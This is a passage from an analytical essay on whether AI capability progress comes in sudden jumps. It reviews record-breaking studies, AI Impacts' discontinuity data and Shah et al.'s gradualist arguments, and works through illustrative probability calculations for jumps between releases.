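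*Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) is a larger study of when records occur. It covers 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks in nine domains, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing. The AI data cover 10,439 algorithms and 385 tasks. In every domain, most attempts fell in long periods without a record, and the waiting times between records had heavy tails. Records also came in clusters, and the longer a task had gone without one, the longer the next usually took. The number of records grew more slowly than the number of attempts but faster than the logarithm of that number.

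Yin and Wang reproduced these patterns with a model in which some attempts start afresh and others improve one component of the best solution so far. Improving one component moves the search to the next, where gains are easier, so records come in bursts. Because of this clustering, jumps in successive releases may not be independent. For a given average rate of jumps, clustering lowers the chance of at least one in a year and raises the chance of several.

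The study counts any score above the previous best as one record, whatever the margin, so its results give little information about the size of jumps. It also does not account for measurement error. Lucky errors alone could not explain the results, because the number of records would then grow only logarithmically, but they could still add false records.

*Record-breaking statistics for random walks in the presence of measurement error* (Edery, Kostinski and colleagues, 2013) uses simulations to show how measurement noise might affect the number of records. In a random walk without drift, the number of records grows with the square root of the number of steps. Noise increased the number of records but did not change this rate of growth. Requiring a new record to beat the old maximum by a fixed margin reduced the number. If step sizes follow an exponential distribution, a margin equal to the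 average step size removes 63% of the records in a long series.

By this reasoning, growth patterns like those of Yin and Wang should be more robust than their counts of records. The comparison is imperfect because Edery and colleagues added noise only to the newest position and compared it with the true earlier positions. On a leaderboard, the earlier scores contain errors too.

M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, measured the size of advances using catalog records of 1.74 million electronic components. They defined the frontier for each capability as the highest 99th-percentile value reached in any year so far, and a substantial advance as a rise in that frontier of more than 26%. Among 29 capabilities, 49 of 63 episodes of advance (78%) lasted only one year. In three-year windows that began with an advance, an average of 79% of the total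 gain came in the first year.

These figures are weaker evidence of sudden progress than they seem. In a wider set of 204 capabilities, advances occurred in 11% of the years. If they had occurred independently at that rate, 89% of episodes would have lasted one year. The three-year windows also favor a large first gain, because each had to start with one. Measurement error could add to the effect. If one year's catalog makes the 99th percentile too high, the measured frontier rises and then stays flat until real progress catches up, which looks like a one-year breakthrough.

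The study's forecasts are a reason to be wary of complicated models. M'Hamdi and Jeong first predicted advances from four measures of the frontier's history, and their forecasts got worse when they added 20 measures of products and competition. When the larger model gave a probability between 20% and 30%, its forecasts averaged 24.0%, but advances followed only 10.7% of the time. Even the smaller model's squared error, 0.0980, was no better than the 0.0975 that a constant forecast of 11% would have had, though nobody could have known that exact rate beforehand.

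The component data are also only weak evidence that records cluster. The longer a capability had gone without an advance, the less likely one became, but this pattern was no longer statistically significant when M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed the average rate of advances to change slowly. Some apparent clustering in other data could likewise be a gradual change in the pace of progress.

### Can ordinary progress reveal the chance of a rare jump?

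A model fitted to past increments assumes that the next large jump will come from the same process as the small ones. Researchers disagree about whether this assumption is reasonable for AI.

The gradualist argument starts from history. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends and measured them in years of progress at the earlier rate. It found that ten events produced 14 jumps of at least 100 years that clearly departed from the past trend. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were jumps of this kind. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it regards its results as a loose upper bound for similar technologies. Chess programs showed no jump of more than ten years between 1984 and 2018.

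Poor data affected this count too. The investigation found 88 apparent jumps of ten years or more, but classed only 20 of them as clear departures from a well-established trend. Two early cotton gins seemed to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time, but this may only reflect a lack of data on earlier gins. The 1.4% figure also can't be used to estimate the chance of a half-year jump, because the jumps it counts are at least 200 times larger.

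*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) explains why jumps might be rare in a field with so much investment. Thousands of researchers work on many separate problems. If progress requires solving all of them, one breakthrough leaves the others as bottlenecks. If progress on one problem can substitute for progress on another, overall progress is a sum of many partly independent gains, which varies less, relative to its size, than any one of them. Researchers also tend to make the easiest large gains first.

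Evidence from AI gives this view some support. Shah and colleagues found only a few tasks on which performance jumped from chance to above 90%, and both of their examples involved roughly ten times as much training compute. Some smaller jumps came from all-or-nothing scoring and disappeared under measures that gave partial credit. However, they acknowledge that all-or-nothing success may be what matters in practice.

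They claim that capability rises fairly smoothly with inputs such as compute and research effort, but they don't claim the same for calendar time. If AI systems began to do much of the research, effort could grow so fast that capability would jump over a short period, even while rising smoothly relative to effort. The argument therefore supports forecasts based on release dates less than it might seem to.

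The main objection is that small variations and rare jumps can have different causes. If a random process has independent changes that follow the same probability distribution at all times, it can be split into a steady drift, continuous small fluctuations and separate jumps. Data from a period without jumps are enough to estimate the size of the fluctuations, but they provide no information about how large a jump would be and little about how often jumps occur. If jumps occur once in ten years on average, there is a 61% chance of seeing none in five years.

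Nuclear weapons are the standard example of a large jump. AI Impacts estimates that they increased the energy released per weight of explosive by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A forecaster who fitted the history of chemical explosives perfectly could still have missed this jump, because it depended on different physics.

Gradualists can reply that such cases are rare across many unrelated fields. There may be a common reason for this even if nobody has identified it, so a forecaster should start with a low probability and raise it only for a specific reason. The disagreement is then about whether advanced AI provides such a reason. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* considers the argument that humans became vastly more successful than other hominids after relatively little evolutionary change. Shah and colleagues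 are most persuaded by arguments about thresholds, such as the argument that a certain level of coherent reasoning makes many abilities possible at once. They still consider a large jump unlikely, because other technologies have thresholds too and rarely progress in jumps.

The low historical rate is a sensible starting point, but a short run of releases without a jump should barely lower it. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a jump separate from ordinary variation a probability of 1.4% per release, and is as confident as if one had occurred in 71 releases. Twelve more releases without a jump lower the probability only to 1/83, or 1.2%. Adding the 0.27% from ordinary variation in the running example gives about 1.5%, so about four-fifths of the forecast comes from the initial assumption. A forecaster who started at 0.1% would get a total of less than 0.4%.

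It is therefore best to report the two parts separately. Better benchmarks and more releases can improve the estimate of ordinary variation, but estimating the probability of a jump from a new mechanism depends mostly on knowledge of the research, such as whether a new training method is about to be tried at a much larger scale.
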